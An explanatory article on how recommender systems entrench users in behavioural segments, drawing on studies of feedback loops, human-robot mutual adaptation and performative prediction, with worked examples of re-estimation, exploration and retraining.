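# Locking users into behavioural segments and the case for periodic re-assignment

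## How a user's segment can come to confirm itself

Streaming services, online shops, news sites and some robots record what someone clicks, plays, skips or buys, infer what kind of user this is, and offer whatever suits that kind. The software that chooses what to offer is called a recommender system. On modern platforms, its choices make up the great majority of what people consume, according to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026). Each inference therefore helps to produce the behaviour used to make the next one. A service that puts someone in the "sport" segment by mistake will show that person mostly sport, collect mostly clicks on sport, and end up with a record that supports the mistake.

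A *segment* is a group of users whom a system treats alike because their recorded behaviour looks similar. The *assignment* is the system's current decision about which segment, profile or model a user gets, and the *served model* is what the user interacts with as a result, such as a recommender, a robot's policy or a language model. *Re-estimation* means measuring a user's tastes or type again from new data, whether or not anything then changes. *Re-assignment* means moving the user to another segment, profile or model. *Retraining* means fitting the served model again on new data, which can leave every user's assignment as it was. *Entrenchment* occurs when the behaviour and data an assignment produces make that assignment harder to overturn. These terms don't cover settings that users choose for themselves, which Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) call customisation in *Responsible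 Personalisation*.

### Why firms sort people into groups

The music service Deezer has assigned new users to segments since 2020, using a system described in *A Semi-Personalized System for User Cold Start Recommendation on Music Streaming Apps* (Briand, Salha-Galvan et al., 2021). Deezer represents each established listener as a list of numbers, called an embedding, computed so that people with similar habits lie close together. A clustering algorithm divides these listeners into 1,000 segments. A neural network then estimates a new user's embedding from their age, their country, any favourite artists they selected at sign-up, and whatever they streamed or skipped on the day they registered. By the end of that day, the system assigns the user to the segment with the nearest centre and recommends the most popular tracks in that segment.

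When a service knows almost nothing about a person, recommending what similar people like can work better than relying on that person's few clicks. Briand and colleagues tested both methods by comparing fifty recommended tracks per newcomer with what the person played over the next 30 days. With one kind of embedding, 22.75% of the tracks chosen by segment turned up in the later listening, against 9.58% of those matched to the individual. With another kind, the two methods nearly tied, at 19.0% and 18.5%. Some of that listening presumably followed Deezer's own recommendations, so the figures reflect influence as well as good prediction. Cleaner evidence comes from a month-long live test, in which newcomers streamed the playlists they were offered more often under the new system than under its predecessor.

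Marketers have further reasons to personalise by segment rather than by individual. Iyengar, Park and Sisodia (2026), in *Customer Prototypicality and the Effectiveness of Segment-Level Personalization*, note that one-to-one systems are expensive, most customers leave little data between purchases, and individual offers are scrutinised for fairness. They also ran an experiment with an outdoor-goods retailer in Asia that sorts its customers into three value tiers. They randomly assigned marketing texts to 96,716 customers, some worded "Recommended for you" and others neutrally. On average, the wording had no detectable effect on purchases. In the top tier, though, it raised purchases among customers close to the centre of their segment, and the benefit shrank with distance from the centre. The published coefficients imply that the effect turned negative about halfway between the most and least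 typical customers. The top tier held only about 1,500 people, and the experiment varied the messages and the products in them, not the tiers, so the result concerns poor fit rather than entrenchment. Still, customers far from the centre had the least certain assignments, and a segment label alone doesn't distinguish them from typical members.

### The loop, step by step

De Pasquale and colleagues write the interaction as a pair of equations. Let *x* stand for the user's internal state (tastes, habits), *r* for what the system recommends, and *y* for what the user visibly does. Then

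*x*(next) = *f*(*x*, *r*) and *y* = *g*(*x*, *r*).

The recommendation enters both. Behaviour depends on what the system showed, and the taste behind the behaviour may depend on it as well. For a user in a segment, one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The user does a few things on arrival. The sample is small, so chance plays a large part in it.
2. The system compares this behaviour with that of its existing users and assigns a segment.
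3. The served model fills the screen with what suits the segment and leaves most other things out.
4. The user picks from what is there.
5. The system adds these picks to the record, and the user now looks more typical of the segment than before.

*The Personalization Paradox* (Ontañón and Zhu, 2021) traces the problem to a conflict between user modelling, which tries to measure a person, and adaptation, which changes the surroundings in which the measurement takes place. Ontañón and Zhu imagine a Netflix viewer whom the service wrongly classifies as liking only science fiction. It then recommends only science fiction, and because the viewer has little else to choose, the viewing history seems to confirm the error. They call this a self-reinforcing loop. They also describe a "moving target", in which the model is right at first, but seeing so much science fiction leaves the viewer wanting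 documentaries.

The argument in *Personalization Paradox in Behavior Change Apps* (Zhu, Dallal and colleagues, 2021) grew out of a fitness app that 53 people used for 21 days. The app estimated whether each person preferred to compare step counts with more active or less active people, and chose which profiles to show them based on that estimate. Its designers left out rankings and step goals because these would have nudged everyone towards comparing themselves with more active people, which would have spoiled the measurement. They conceded that this probably made the app less motivating. The study did not measure the strength of the self-confirming loop, so the paradox remains a conceptual argument illustrated by the app's design.

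Part of this has an older and much better-known name, the filter bubble. It comes from Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, which warned that personalisation gives each of us a separate universe of information. Here the term means a narrowing over time of what a user is shown, caused by personalisation. Researchers have used it more loosely. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, coded 40 empirical studies and found that some looked for the bubble in what the system recommends, others in what users consume, and others in what users come to want. These correspond roughly to three parts of the loop above, namely what the served model puts on the screen, what the user picks, and the user's internal state. Any one of them can narrow without the others. The evidence is mixed on whether real users do narrow over months.

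Retraining does not break the loop by itself. When engineers refit the served model, they use logs in which people in the sport segment watched sport because that is what they were shown. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes how this exposure bias pushes later generations of a model to recommend items similar to those of the past. The refit model may well choose better sport videos, but the logs contain no new evidence for moving anyone out of the sport segment. Some updates combine retraining with re-estimation. Deezer's periodic updates of its listener embeddings, for example, take in recent listening. But whether recent listening can move someone to a different segment depends on what that person had the chance to hear.

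### Three histories behind the same log

Suppose that after some months, the log of a user in the sport segment contains almost nothing but sport. The simplest explanation is that the user likes sport and the assignment was correct from the start, so a stable assignment is not evidence of a fault. But three other histories would produce a similar log, and re-estimation helps more with some of them than with others.

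One way a segment can confirm itself is through an early mistake that is never tested. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analyses the general form of this problem, known as the hot stove effect. Learners return to options they overrate and so discover the error, but they avoid options they underrate, so that error persists. In Denrell's example, a learner draws two payoffs from an option whose true average is zero and whose standard deviation is one. If the average of the two is positive, the learner draws ten more; if not, only one more. The final estimates average −0.14, and 59% of them fall below zero, even though every learner just averages the payoffs it saw. This happens because the ten extra draws dilute a positive first average more than the single extra draw dilutes a negative one. After a first average of +1, ten more draws bring the expected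 estimate down to 1/6, while after a first average of −1, one more draw brings it up only to −2/3.

For the user in the sport segment, cooking is the option the learner underrates. Re-estimation can correct this kind of error, since the bias fades as samples accumulate, but it needs new samples of cooking. If the learner stops offering cooking altogether, its first estimate will never be corrected.

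A segment can also confirm itself without an unlucky start, if the service misreads gaps in its data. A user who has never clicked on a cooking video may dislike cooking, or may never have been offered one. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because the chance of seeing a response depends on what the response would be. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) show how badly a plain average of such data can mislead. They took a complete table of film ratings, revealed about 5% of the entries in a realistic pattern (people seldom rate films they dislike), and scored two sets of predictions. The true average error was 0.102 for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Averaging over only the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse set look better.

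Their remedy is to divide each observed response by its propensity, the probability that it would enter the data. This recovered both true values almost exactly. Re-estimation can therefore correct this kind of misreading from existing logs, but only if, as Schnabel and colleagues specify, every item had some chance of appearing and the analyst knows or can estimate that chance. The corrected estimate also becomes noisier as exposure becomes more uneven.

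The remaining possibility is that the user has really changed. The change may have nothing to do with the service, as when someone takes up running. If it makes an old assignment out of date, re-estimation is the right tool, provided the user has some way to show the new taste. A taste that the service itself has shaped is harder to deal with. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this effect on the user's interests from narrowness in what a system selects. In the paper's simulation, the system showed five items at a time, and the user's interest in an item rose a little with each click and fell each time the user passed it over. Under four of the five recommenders tested, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon shrank to the same five items. Under the fifth, which recommended items at random, this happened slowly.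 The simulation assumes that clicks increase interest and does not test whether they do so in real users.

A recommender with exact knowledge of the simulated user's interests drove those interests to extremes faster than the learning algorithms that had to explore. Accurate measurement therefore does not stop a system from changing a user's taste. Re-estimation will measure the new taste correctly and confirm the segment, but without a comparison user who saw something else, it cannot show how much of that taste the service produced.

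### Sport or cooking: a worked example

A user might click on 30% of the sport videos and 40% of the cooking videos they are shown. On the first day, the service shows them five of each. There is about a one in four chance that they will happen to click on more sport videos than cooking videos. If they do, the service puts them in the sport segment.

The service then shows 90 sport videos and 10 cooking videos. The expected clicks are 27 on sport and 4 on cooking, so 87% of the user's clicks are on sport. If the first day had gone the other way, the service would have shown 10 sport videos and 90 cooking videos. The expected clicks would have been 3 on sport and 36 on cooking, or 92% on cooking, so the same person would have confirmed either segment. The wrong segment, sport, also reduces the expected total from 39 clicks to 31. The click share doesn't identify the users who really belong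 in sport either. Someone with the opposite tastes, who clicks on 40% of sport videos and 30% of cooking videos, would be expected to produce 36 clicks on sport and 3 on cooking, or 92% on sport. With so few clicks, the difference between 87% and 92% could easily be due to chance.

Dividing by exposure gives a better estimate. The rate is 30% for sport (27 out of 90) and 40% for cooking (4 out of 10), so the estimate now correctly favours cooking, but only weakly. The standard error of the gap, the typical size of the chance error in it, is about 16 percentage points, so a 10-point gap is roughly 0.6 standard errors. Sport would still come out ahead in a bit more than a quarter of such samples. At this mix of videos, the service would need to show over 1,000 before the expected gap reached two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. With an even split, it would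 need about 360.

Retraining could make this even less clear. Suppose the retrained model gets better at choosing sport videos because it has plenty of data on them, and the user's click rate on sport rises from 30% to 40%. The gap between sport and cooking disappears, even though the user likes cooking as much as before and has only been getting better sport videos than cooking videos.

Now suppose the service shows the user 100 sport videos and no cooking videos. The click rate on cooking is zero out of zero, and reweighting the data cannot produce an estimate. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) makes the general point that logs contain no information about the reward from actions the system never chose. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) shows that standard learning methods can fail catastrophically on such logs. One of the remedies it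 studies is to restrict the choice to options that the old system sometimes showed, which would rule out cooking for this user. The service can only get evidence about cooking through exploration, which means deliberately showing the user some videos that the current assignment would not choose.

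## A robot partner that follows its user, and one that leads

In the sport and cooking example, the service could learn whether the user was interested in cooking only by showing some cooking content. Experiments on human-robot teams show what can happen when a system tests its user in this way. They are easier to interpret than a recommender's logs because the researchers decide in advance which strategy is better.

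In the first experiment, described in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016), a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. They can turn it so that the robot faces towards the door or away from it. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensor then has the exit in view, but the person doesn't know this. All 69 participants, recruited online, initially preferred the worse direction. The researchers had encouraged this by saying that the table was already turned slightly that way, and they excluded anyone who still preferred the better direction. Participants clicked a button to turn the table and watched a video of the result. If the person and the robot turned in opposite directions, the table didn't move.

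In the second experiment, from *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), 51 people used a joystick to steer a real robot arm and clear two bottles off a table. The researchers asked each person which bottle to take first, then made the other one the better first goal. Joystick inputs are only requests, so the robot can override the person completely.

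Both experiments compared three policies:

- **Fixed.** The robot always works towards the better goal, whatever the person does.
- **One-way adaptation.** The robot works out what the person prefers and helps with that. In the table experiment it did so through cross-training, in which person and robot swap roles for a round.
- **Mutual adaptation.** The robot tries the better goal first, watches whether the person comes along, and complies with the person's choice if they don't.

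### Estimating how willing someone is to change

The mutual-adaptation robot keeps track of the person's current goal, but it also estimates how readily the person will drop it. Nikolaidis and colleagues call this hidden quantity adaptability, written α. When person and robot disagree, the model assumes that the person switches to the robot's strategy with probability α and keeps to their own with probability 1 − α. The robot starts by giving equal weight to five possible values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and updates these weights by Bayes' rule:

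new weight on α ∝ (probability of what the person just did, given α) × old weight on α.

Suppose the person refuses to switch. The robot multiplies each starting weight of 20% by 1 − α and rescales, which gives 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%. Its average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and a second refusal brings it down to about 0.17. If the person had switched straight away, the estimate would have risen to 0.75. (The table model also allows for occasional random moves, which this arithmetic leaves out.)

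A planning algorithm then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, taking into account what the person's response would reveal. In the bottle experiment, the better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of clear disagreement subtracted 0.32 points. Three such steps cancel nearly all of the one-point gain, so holding out is worthwhile only against someone who is likely to switch soon. The robot's first moves therefore also test how likely the person is to switch. The table-carrying robot begins by turning against the person's stated preference. The arm can begin by moving straight ahead, without committing to either bottle, while it monitors the joystick, as Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*.

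The robot can mistake a person's reluctance to adapt for adaptability. In a pilot of the table task with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues used a model in which people react only to the previous step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot switched strategies at the same moment, so they still disagreed. When the person then went back to their original strategy, this matched the robot's previous move, and the robot treated it as a sign of adaptability. The full experiment used a model with a three-step memory, which classed the same behaviour as reluctance to adapt.

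### Who switched, and whom they trusted

| Robot policy | Table: switched to the better way | Bottles: switched to the better one | Trust, compared with mutual adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Everyone (no other way to finish) | The robot always took it | Lower in both experiments |
| One-way adaptation | 26% | 2 of 17 people, in any trial | About the same |
| Mutual adaptation | 57% | 9 of 16 in the last trial; 12 of 16 in at least one of three | – |

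The gap in the table experiment was 31 points (57% versus 26%), but with 23 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from a few points to nearly 60. The result of the bottle experiment was in the same direction, and only one of the people who changed bottles gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

A robot that went along with people's first choice therefore kept most of them on a worse strategy that many would have left. It kept estimating each person's goal from the joystick and would have followed a change of mind, but it never did anything that might prompt one. In recommender terms, it re-estimated continuously but did not explore, and most of its users gave it nothing new to learn from.

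But the experiments measured people's willingness to go along with a machine. The participants didn't discover that the other strategy was better. Nobody told them why the robot was turning the other way, and in the bottle task the better goal was whichever one they had not picked. A robot with a mistaken idea of the better goal could presumably have led many of the same people to a worse one. The results show that a first preference can be loosely held, which is a reason to test it, but switching under pressure isn't evidence of a new preference.

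People also trusted the robot less when it ignored them. In the bottle experiment, trust in the mutual-adaptation robot averaged 3.94 on a five-point scale, significantly higher than trust in the fixed one. Trust didn't differ significantly between the mutual-adaptation and one-way arms, but with groups of 16 and 17, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. The table experiment tested this more directly and found that trust in the mutual-adaptation robot was at most half a point lower than in the cross-trained one. A fifth of the people who worked with the fixed table robot made negative comments about it, and one called it "stubborn". Satisfaction with the team's performance didn't differ detectably between the fixed and mutual-adaptation robots, possibly because the sessions were so short.

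### The user also learns about the robot

A follow-up experiment comes close to periodic re-estimation. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (2017), Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa had 43 people carry the table four times with the mutual-adaptation robot. After the second trial they reset the robot's estimate of α to its starting point, so that it tried to lead everyone again. They expected that people who had refused to follow the robot at first would trust it more by then, and so would follow it.

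Trust rose among these people, but only 13% of them, about three people, switched to the better strategy. Everyone who had switched earlier stayed with it. Overall, the share using it went from 47% to 53%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

These people may have been unwilling to change from the start, as the robot first estimated. But they may also have learned to hold out, because the first two trials had shown them that their own way worked and that the robot would eventually comply, and their confidence in completing the task had gone up. A further experiment supports this second explanation. After carrying the table, 58 people had to pass the robot in a hallway, where it again began by opposing their preference. Of those who had held out with the table, 79% held out again. One explained that HERB, the robot, "would eventually figure it out". Of those who had followed the robot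 with the table, only half followed it in the hallway. Nikolaidis and colleagues calculate that behaviour in the first task explained about 12% of the variation in the second, so α is at best a weak guide to how the same person will behave in a new situation.

Clearing a user's profile wouldn't remove this form of entrenchment. People kept what they had learned about the robot after the researchers reset its estimate, so a second measurement of the same user partly measures the effect of the first assignment.

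Drivers can likewise learn that a cautious self-driving car always gives way, and then stop letting it merge. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that estimates both the driver's immediate strategy and their slower-changing belief about whether the car will yield. Earlier controllers kept their influence over drivers by behaving unpredictably, which reduced trust. BAIT is designed to balance influence and trust. In a user study, people trusted it more than they trusted controllers designed only for influence, and it merged about as effectively.

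### Assistants for users of unknown type

Some robots sort people much as Deezer sorts listeners. In one project that Nikolaidis and colleagues summarise, researchers watched people carry out a hand-finishing task with a robot and found that the participants followed a few dominant strategies. The researchers grouped the participants into types, learned a policy for each type, and had the robot infer which type a new worker belonged to.

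Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*, consider an assistant that uses one policy for everybody without inferring each user's type. For each type, they measure how far this policy's total reward falls short of that of the best policy for the type. Their first theorem shows that in some problems the worst shortfall is arbitrarily large, even for the single policy that minimises it.

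For example, if one type of user gains *M* points from action A and nothing from B, and the other type the reverse, an assistant that can't tell them apart and chooses A with probability *p* loses (1 − *p*)*M* on average with the first type and *pM* with the second. At least one of these losses is *M*/2 or more, whatever *p* is, and *M* can be as large as we like. The theorem shows only that such problems exist, not that they are common.

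The remedy is to watch the user's actions, estimate the type, and switch to the policy made for the nearest known type, which amounts to re-assignment. A second theorem shows that the loss shrinks towards zero as the estimate improves, if similar types want similar things and behave similarly. Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on 441 simulated users in a small fruit-gathering game. The fixed policies avoided all fruit, which was safe but didn't help users who wanted some. The adaptive assistants did much better in the worst case, even though some types behaved too similarly for the system to distinguish them.

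The simulated users never responded to the assistant, though, so the self-confirming loop could not arise. They also kept the same type throughout, whereas real users change. Detecting those changes requires other algorithms.

*NestRL* drops the assumption that users don't respond. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) train software agents for a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two players must both make the same dish, out of three, without talking. They first train partners against players that never switch dishes, so that these partners learn to adapt. They then freeze the partners and train the final agent against them.

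Agents of five existing designs, trained only with unchanging partners, succeeded with such partners about 95% of the time. Their success rates fell to between 35% and 56% with new adaptive partners. Training the same designs with adaptive partners raised these rates to between 68% and 92%. An assistant that does very well in tests with unchanging users can therefore still do badly with users who adapt to it.

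The adaptive partners had learned to wait and see what the other player would cook, but two players who both wait make no progress. The final agent learned to commit to a dish first, which it did in about 80% of episodes, and its partner followed in 84% of these. When partners could each make only some of the dishes, the agent learned to pick up a single ingredient and hold it while watching how the partner reacted. In 61% of episodes where the ingredient didn't suit the partner, the agent switched to a dish that did. Only 21% of these switches led to a finished dish, but the pair finished none when the agent didn't switch.

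Biswas and colleagues also trained pairs of agents together from scratch. The agents always succeeded with their training partners but only 19% of the time with agents from other pairs, because each pair had developed its own habits. Smooth cooperation between a system and a long-standing user could likewise come from habits they have formed together, which would make it weak evidence that the original assignment suited the user.

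In a study with 25 people, teams finished a dish in 79.6% of episodes with the NestRL agent and in 52.0% with PACE, the strongest of the existing designs. The study compared two complete agents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Completing any of the three dishes counted as success, so the result is about agreeing on a plan and doesn't show that the agent can help someone switch from a worse plan to a better one.

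### How far this carries over to everyday systems

These tasks are much simpler than personalisation in practice. The table and bottle robots chose between two strategies, and the better one was already known, whereas a video service doesn't know whether a viewer would be better off with cooking videos. People in the table task could also see every disagreement, because the table stopped moving and a message explained why, but a viewer gets no such message about videos that a recommender leaves out. Nikolaidis and colleagues expect more complex behaviour where people think about a long history or what the other side believes, as in poker.

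There is also little evidence about longer periods. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found that only seven dealt with two-way adaptation and only 11 observed people for more than one episode. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) lists 77 reports from a search specifically for two-way adaptation, many with fewer than 50 participants.

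*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who repeatedly used a navigation robot in a museum. They gradually learned when to step in and when to leave things to the robot, and some waited until it seemed stuck. Their confidence in acting alongside it also varied with the crowds and background noise, so a fixed value of α for each person would not have captured this variation.

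## A video service that retrains on the behaviour it causes

The robots in those experiments worked with each person for a few rounds, but a video service may refit its model every day for years, each time on viewing data that earlier versions helped to produce. Performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory that dates from 2020, studies where this repeated retraining ends up.

Some of its more reassuring results show that retraining can gradually correct a bad first prediction, even when that prediction strongly affects what people watch. But this works only if the service keeps showing everything at least occasionally and people's tastes don't change. Locking users into segments can violate both conditions.

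### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) begin *Performative Prediction* with a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They describe such situations with a *distribution map*. For a model with settings θ, the map gives the distribution D(θ) of the data that would come in after the model was deployed. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

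Repeated retraining means deploying a model, collecting data from the distribution it causes, fitting the model that does best on those data, and deploying that one in turn:

θ(next) = the model with the lowest average error on data from D(θ).

A *performatively stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it causes. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error of all candidate models when each is measured on the data it would cause. These can be different models.

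Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the same equations can describe viewers. Suppose half of a service's users are sport fans. When the model predicts a 50% chance of watching for everybody, fans watch a certain sport video 60% of the time and other users 40%. Each percentage point the model adds to its prediction for fans makes them 0.3 points more likely to watch, because the service shows them the video more prominently. Other users become 0.3 points less likely to watch for each point the model subtracts from their prediction, because the service shows them the video less prominently.

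The first retraining raises the prediction for fans to 60%. Fans then watch 63% of the time, so the next prediction is 63%, the one after that is 63.9%, and the series settles at 64.3%, where the prediction is exactly right. The optimal model instead predicts 75% for fans, who then watch only 67.5% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.225 against 0.230), because it pushes the two groups' behaviour further apart, which makes everyone easier to predict.

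Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the two ways of reducing error learning and steering in their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Learning means fitting the model to people's current behaviour, while steering means changing that behaviour to make it easier to predict. Each refit in repeated retraining only learns, although the deployed model still influences people as a side effect. "Optimal" here means having the lowest prediction error for the service, so an optimal model may be no better for the users.

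The survey also compares stable points to echo chambers, since the data a service collects at a stable point give it no reason to change its model, even if a better one exists. A service can check for stability by refitting its model on current data and seeing whether the result improves. It can't check for optimality this way because current data, like the sport user's log, generally don't show how people would behave under a model the service hasn't deployed.

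### When retraining settles down

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. It involves three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** If two models differ by one unit, the data they cause differ by at most ε. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
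- **Smoothness, β.** If the data change by one unit, the slope of the error curve changes by at most β.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** The error curve bends upwards at a rate of at least γ everywhere, so it has one clear lowest point.

Retraining converges if ε < γ/β.

Changing the deployed model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which tilts the error curve by at most εβ. Because the curve bends at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point, which is the next model, moves by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below one, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, so both converge to the same stable point. With a ratio of 0.5, for example, the distance to that point at least halves every round. Stable and optimal models are also close to each other when ε is small, so the distinction matters mainly where the model strongly influences the data.

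Retraining can fail to converge if any one of these assumptions doesn't hold. One of the paper's counterexamples works like a crude traffic forecast. Drivers avoid a road that is forecast to be congested, which leaves it clear, and they fill a road that is forecast to be clear. A forecaster who retrains on the latest outcome alternates between the two forecasts forever, and no stable point exists.

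*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) generalizes from this example, pointing out that whenever decisions depend on whether a prediction passes a threshold, the distribution map contains jumps and stable points may not exist. Assigning users to segments involves such thresholds, so a tiny change in someone's estimated taste can move them into another segment and replace most of what is on their screen. Even without jumps, finding a stable point can be computationally hard when feedback is strong. If no single model is stable, the service can instead look for a stable mixture, choosing among several models at random. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a result for such mixtures that holds for any distribution map.

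### People who respond slowly

The basic theory has no memory. A given model always leads to the same data, whatever the service deployed before. Real viewers have habits, and Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the model. They call the rule that connects them a transition map:

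*d*(next) = Tr(*d*, θ).

In one of the paper's examples, a fixed share of behaviour responds to the new model in each round and the rest carries over. Suppose the share is a quarter, a round lasts a week, and a service moves someone from the sport segment to the cooking segment. After one week, 75% of that person's behaviour still carries over from before the move. After four weeks, about 32% does. A service that re-estimates the user's segment in the first week mostly measures the effects of the old assignment and may move the user straight back.

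*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that stability now requires both that users have stopped adapting to the model and that the model is the best fit to the behaviour they have settled into. The condition for convergence is also stricter. Brown and colleagues require ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now also limits how much current behaviour carries over into the next round. For squared error, β equals γ, so the limit on ε falls from 1 to 0.5. They show that this stricter limit is necessary with an example in which each change to the model is 2ε times as large as the one before. With ε at 0.6, the changes grow by 20% a round, whereas they would shrink by 40% a round if people had no memory.

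Groups can also respond at different speeds. In another of the paper's examples, one group reacts to the current model, the next group to the model before it, and so on. The service can retrain every round or wait until the slowest group has caught up. Brown and colleagues compared these schedules in a simulation of loan applicants in three groups. Waiting took longer overall, but except where applicants responded most strongly, it needed fewer retrainings, which is useful if each one is expensive.

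Waiting to retrain did little for fairness between the groups. Over the first ten rounds, the group that reacted fastest received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest when the lender retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited. The gap closed later. The groups in this simulation differed only in how soon they reacted, so any schedule that suits the average user will retrain the model while some people are still adjusting.

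Users also change for reasons unrelated to the service. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats the data as a blend in which a share α comes from a source that the model doesn't affect, such as the sporting calendar. This makes it easier for retraining to keep up with the stable point, because feedback acts only on the remaining 1 − α. If at least 40% of the data always comes from outside, the limit on sensitivity rises by two thirds. But the stable point moves as the outside world changes. Retraining follows it well when it drifts slowly, but badly when it changes fast and unpredictably. A permanent segment assignment is therefore a poor fit for users whose circumstances change.

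### Watch time that depends on its own prediction

A service that decides what is on the screen may have far more influence than these theorems allow. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can still work under strong feedback if the outcome has some component that doesn't depend on the model. The main example is a service that predicts how long people will watch a video. Videos with high predictions get more prominent places, which increases the time people spend on them:

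average watch time = *a* × quality + *b* × predicted watch time.

The *feedback strength*, *b*, is how much the outcome observed later changes when the deployed prediction changes by one unit. Quality is the stable signal, and *a* is its weight.

At each retraining, the service chooses the prediction *f* that minimises the average of (*f* − watch time)² + *d* × *f*². The second term is a penalty on large predictions, a common technique known as regularisation, and the service chooses its size *d*. Setting the derivative to zero gives *f* = average watch time / (1 + *d*), so

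next prediction = (*a* × quality + *b* × current prediction) / (1 + *d*).

To find the fixed point, set the next prediction equal to the current one and solve:

fixed point = *a* × quality / (1 + *d* − *b*).

Subtracting the fixed point from both sides of the update shows that each retraining multiplies the remaining error by *b*/(1 + *d*). The error therefore shrinks to zero only if *b* lies between −(1 + *d*) and 1 + *d*.

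The following table applies this to a video of quality 1, with *a* = 0.2 and a first prediction of 3, which is far too high.

| Retrainings | *b* = 0.8, no penalty | *b* = 1.2, no penalty | *b* = 1.2, *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.76 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 2.02 | 5.91 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 23.8 | 0.92 |
| Limit | 1 | none | 0.67 |

In the first case, the service's own prediction counts four times as much as quality, but retraining still moves the prediction towards 1. After ten rounds, 11% of the initial error remains. Stronger feedback slows this down. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, the error takes 22 rounds to fall below a tenth of its initial size.

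With *b* = 1.2 and no penalty, the fixed point is −1, an impossible watch time, and retraining moves the prediction away from it. A penalty of 0.5 restores convergence, at the same speed as in the first case, since 1.2/1.5 is also 0.8. But the prediction settles at 0.67 while people actually watch for 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.67 = 1.0, so the penalty makes predictions stable by keeping them a third too low.

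This may not matter if the service only wants to rank videos, because the penalty shrinks all predictions in the same proportion. Hardt concludes that strong feedback preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers. A service can also drop the penalty and rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. This recovers the right proportions under any positive *b*, unless the first predictions were the exact opposite of quality.

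However, the ranking is only guaranteed to match quality if feedback is equally strong for all videos. A video of quality 1 with *b* = 0.8 settles at 1, as above. A video of quality 2 with *b* = 0.5 settles at 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so it ranks lower despite being better. Hardt's equations allow for such differences, and a service could easily create them, for example by playing sport videos automatically but requiring users to click on cooking videos.

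The calculation above assumes that each retraining uses only data from the latest round. Pooling the logs of all rounds with equal weight can slow the correction of an early error. In the first case, 54% of the initial error remains after ten retrainings with pooled logs, compared with 11% when the service uses only the latest round. Hardt finds a similar slowdown for language models that train partly on their own output, when developers keep all the old data.

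### Measuring the feedback, and how that goes wrong

A service that knew *b* could separate its own influence from the quality of the video. Hardt shows that two retrainings are enough to find *b*. In the first case above, the prediction went from 3 to 2.6 and then to 2.28, changing by −0.4 and then −0.32. The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.8, which is *b*. (With a penalty, *b* is this ratio multiplied by 1 + *d*.) The quality component is 2.6 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.2, and the stable point is 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1. The service could go straight to that prediction.

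This would be very useful for re-estimating users, but it works only if nothing else changes between the two retrainings. Suppose a tournament ends in that time, and the quality component of a sport video falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The second retraining now gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 2.18. The ratio of the changes is −0.42/−0.4 = 1.05, so feedback appears stronger than its true value of 0.8. The formula then gives a quality component of −0.55 and a stable point of 11, when the true values are now 0.1 and 0.5.

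Hardt notes that when quality or feedback varies over time, the ratio no longer isolates *b* unless one knows more about how they vary. Ordinary retraining works better than this shortcut in that case. As long as the feedback stays safely below 1 + *d* in every round, the influence of the first prediction still fades, although later predictions may not converge to a single point.

Random variation in the data causes similar trouble, because the calculation divides one small change by another. Standard margins of error can also be misleading. In the experiments of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), confidence intervals that were valid for the result of one retraining were not automatically valid for the stable point. A service may have a fairly precise estimate from its latest data and still be unsure where repeated retraining will settle.

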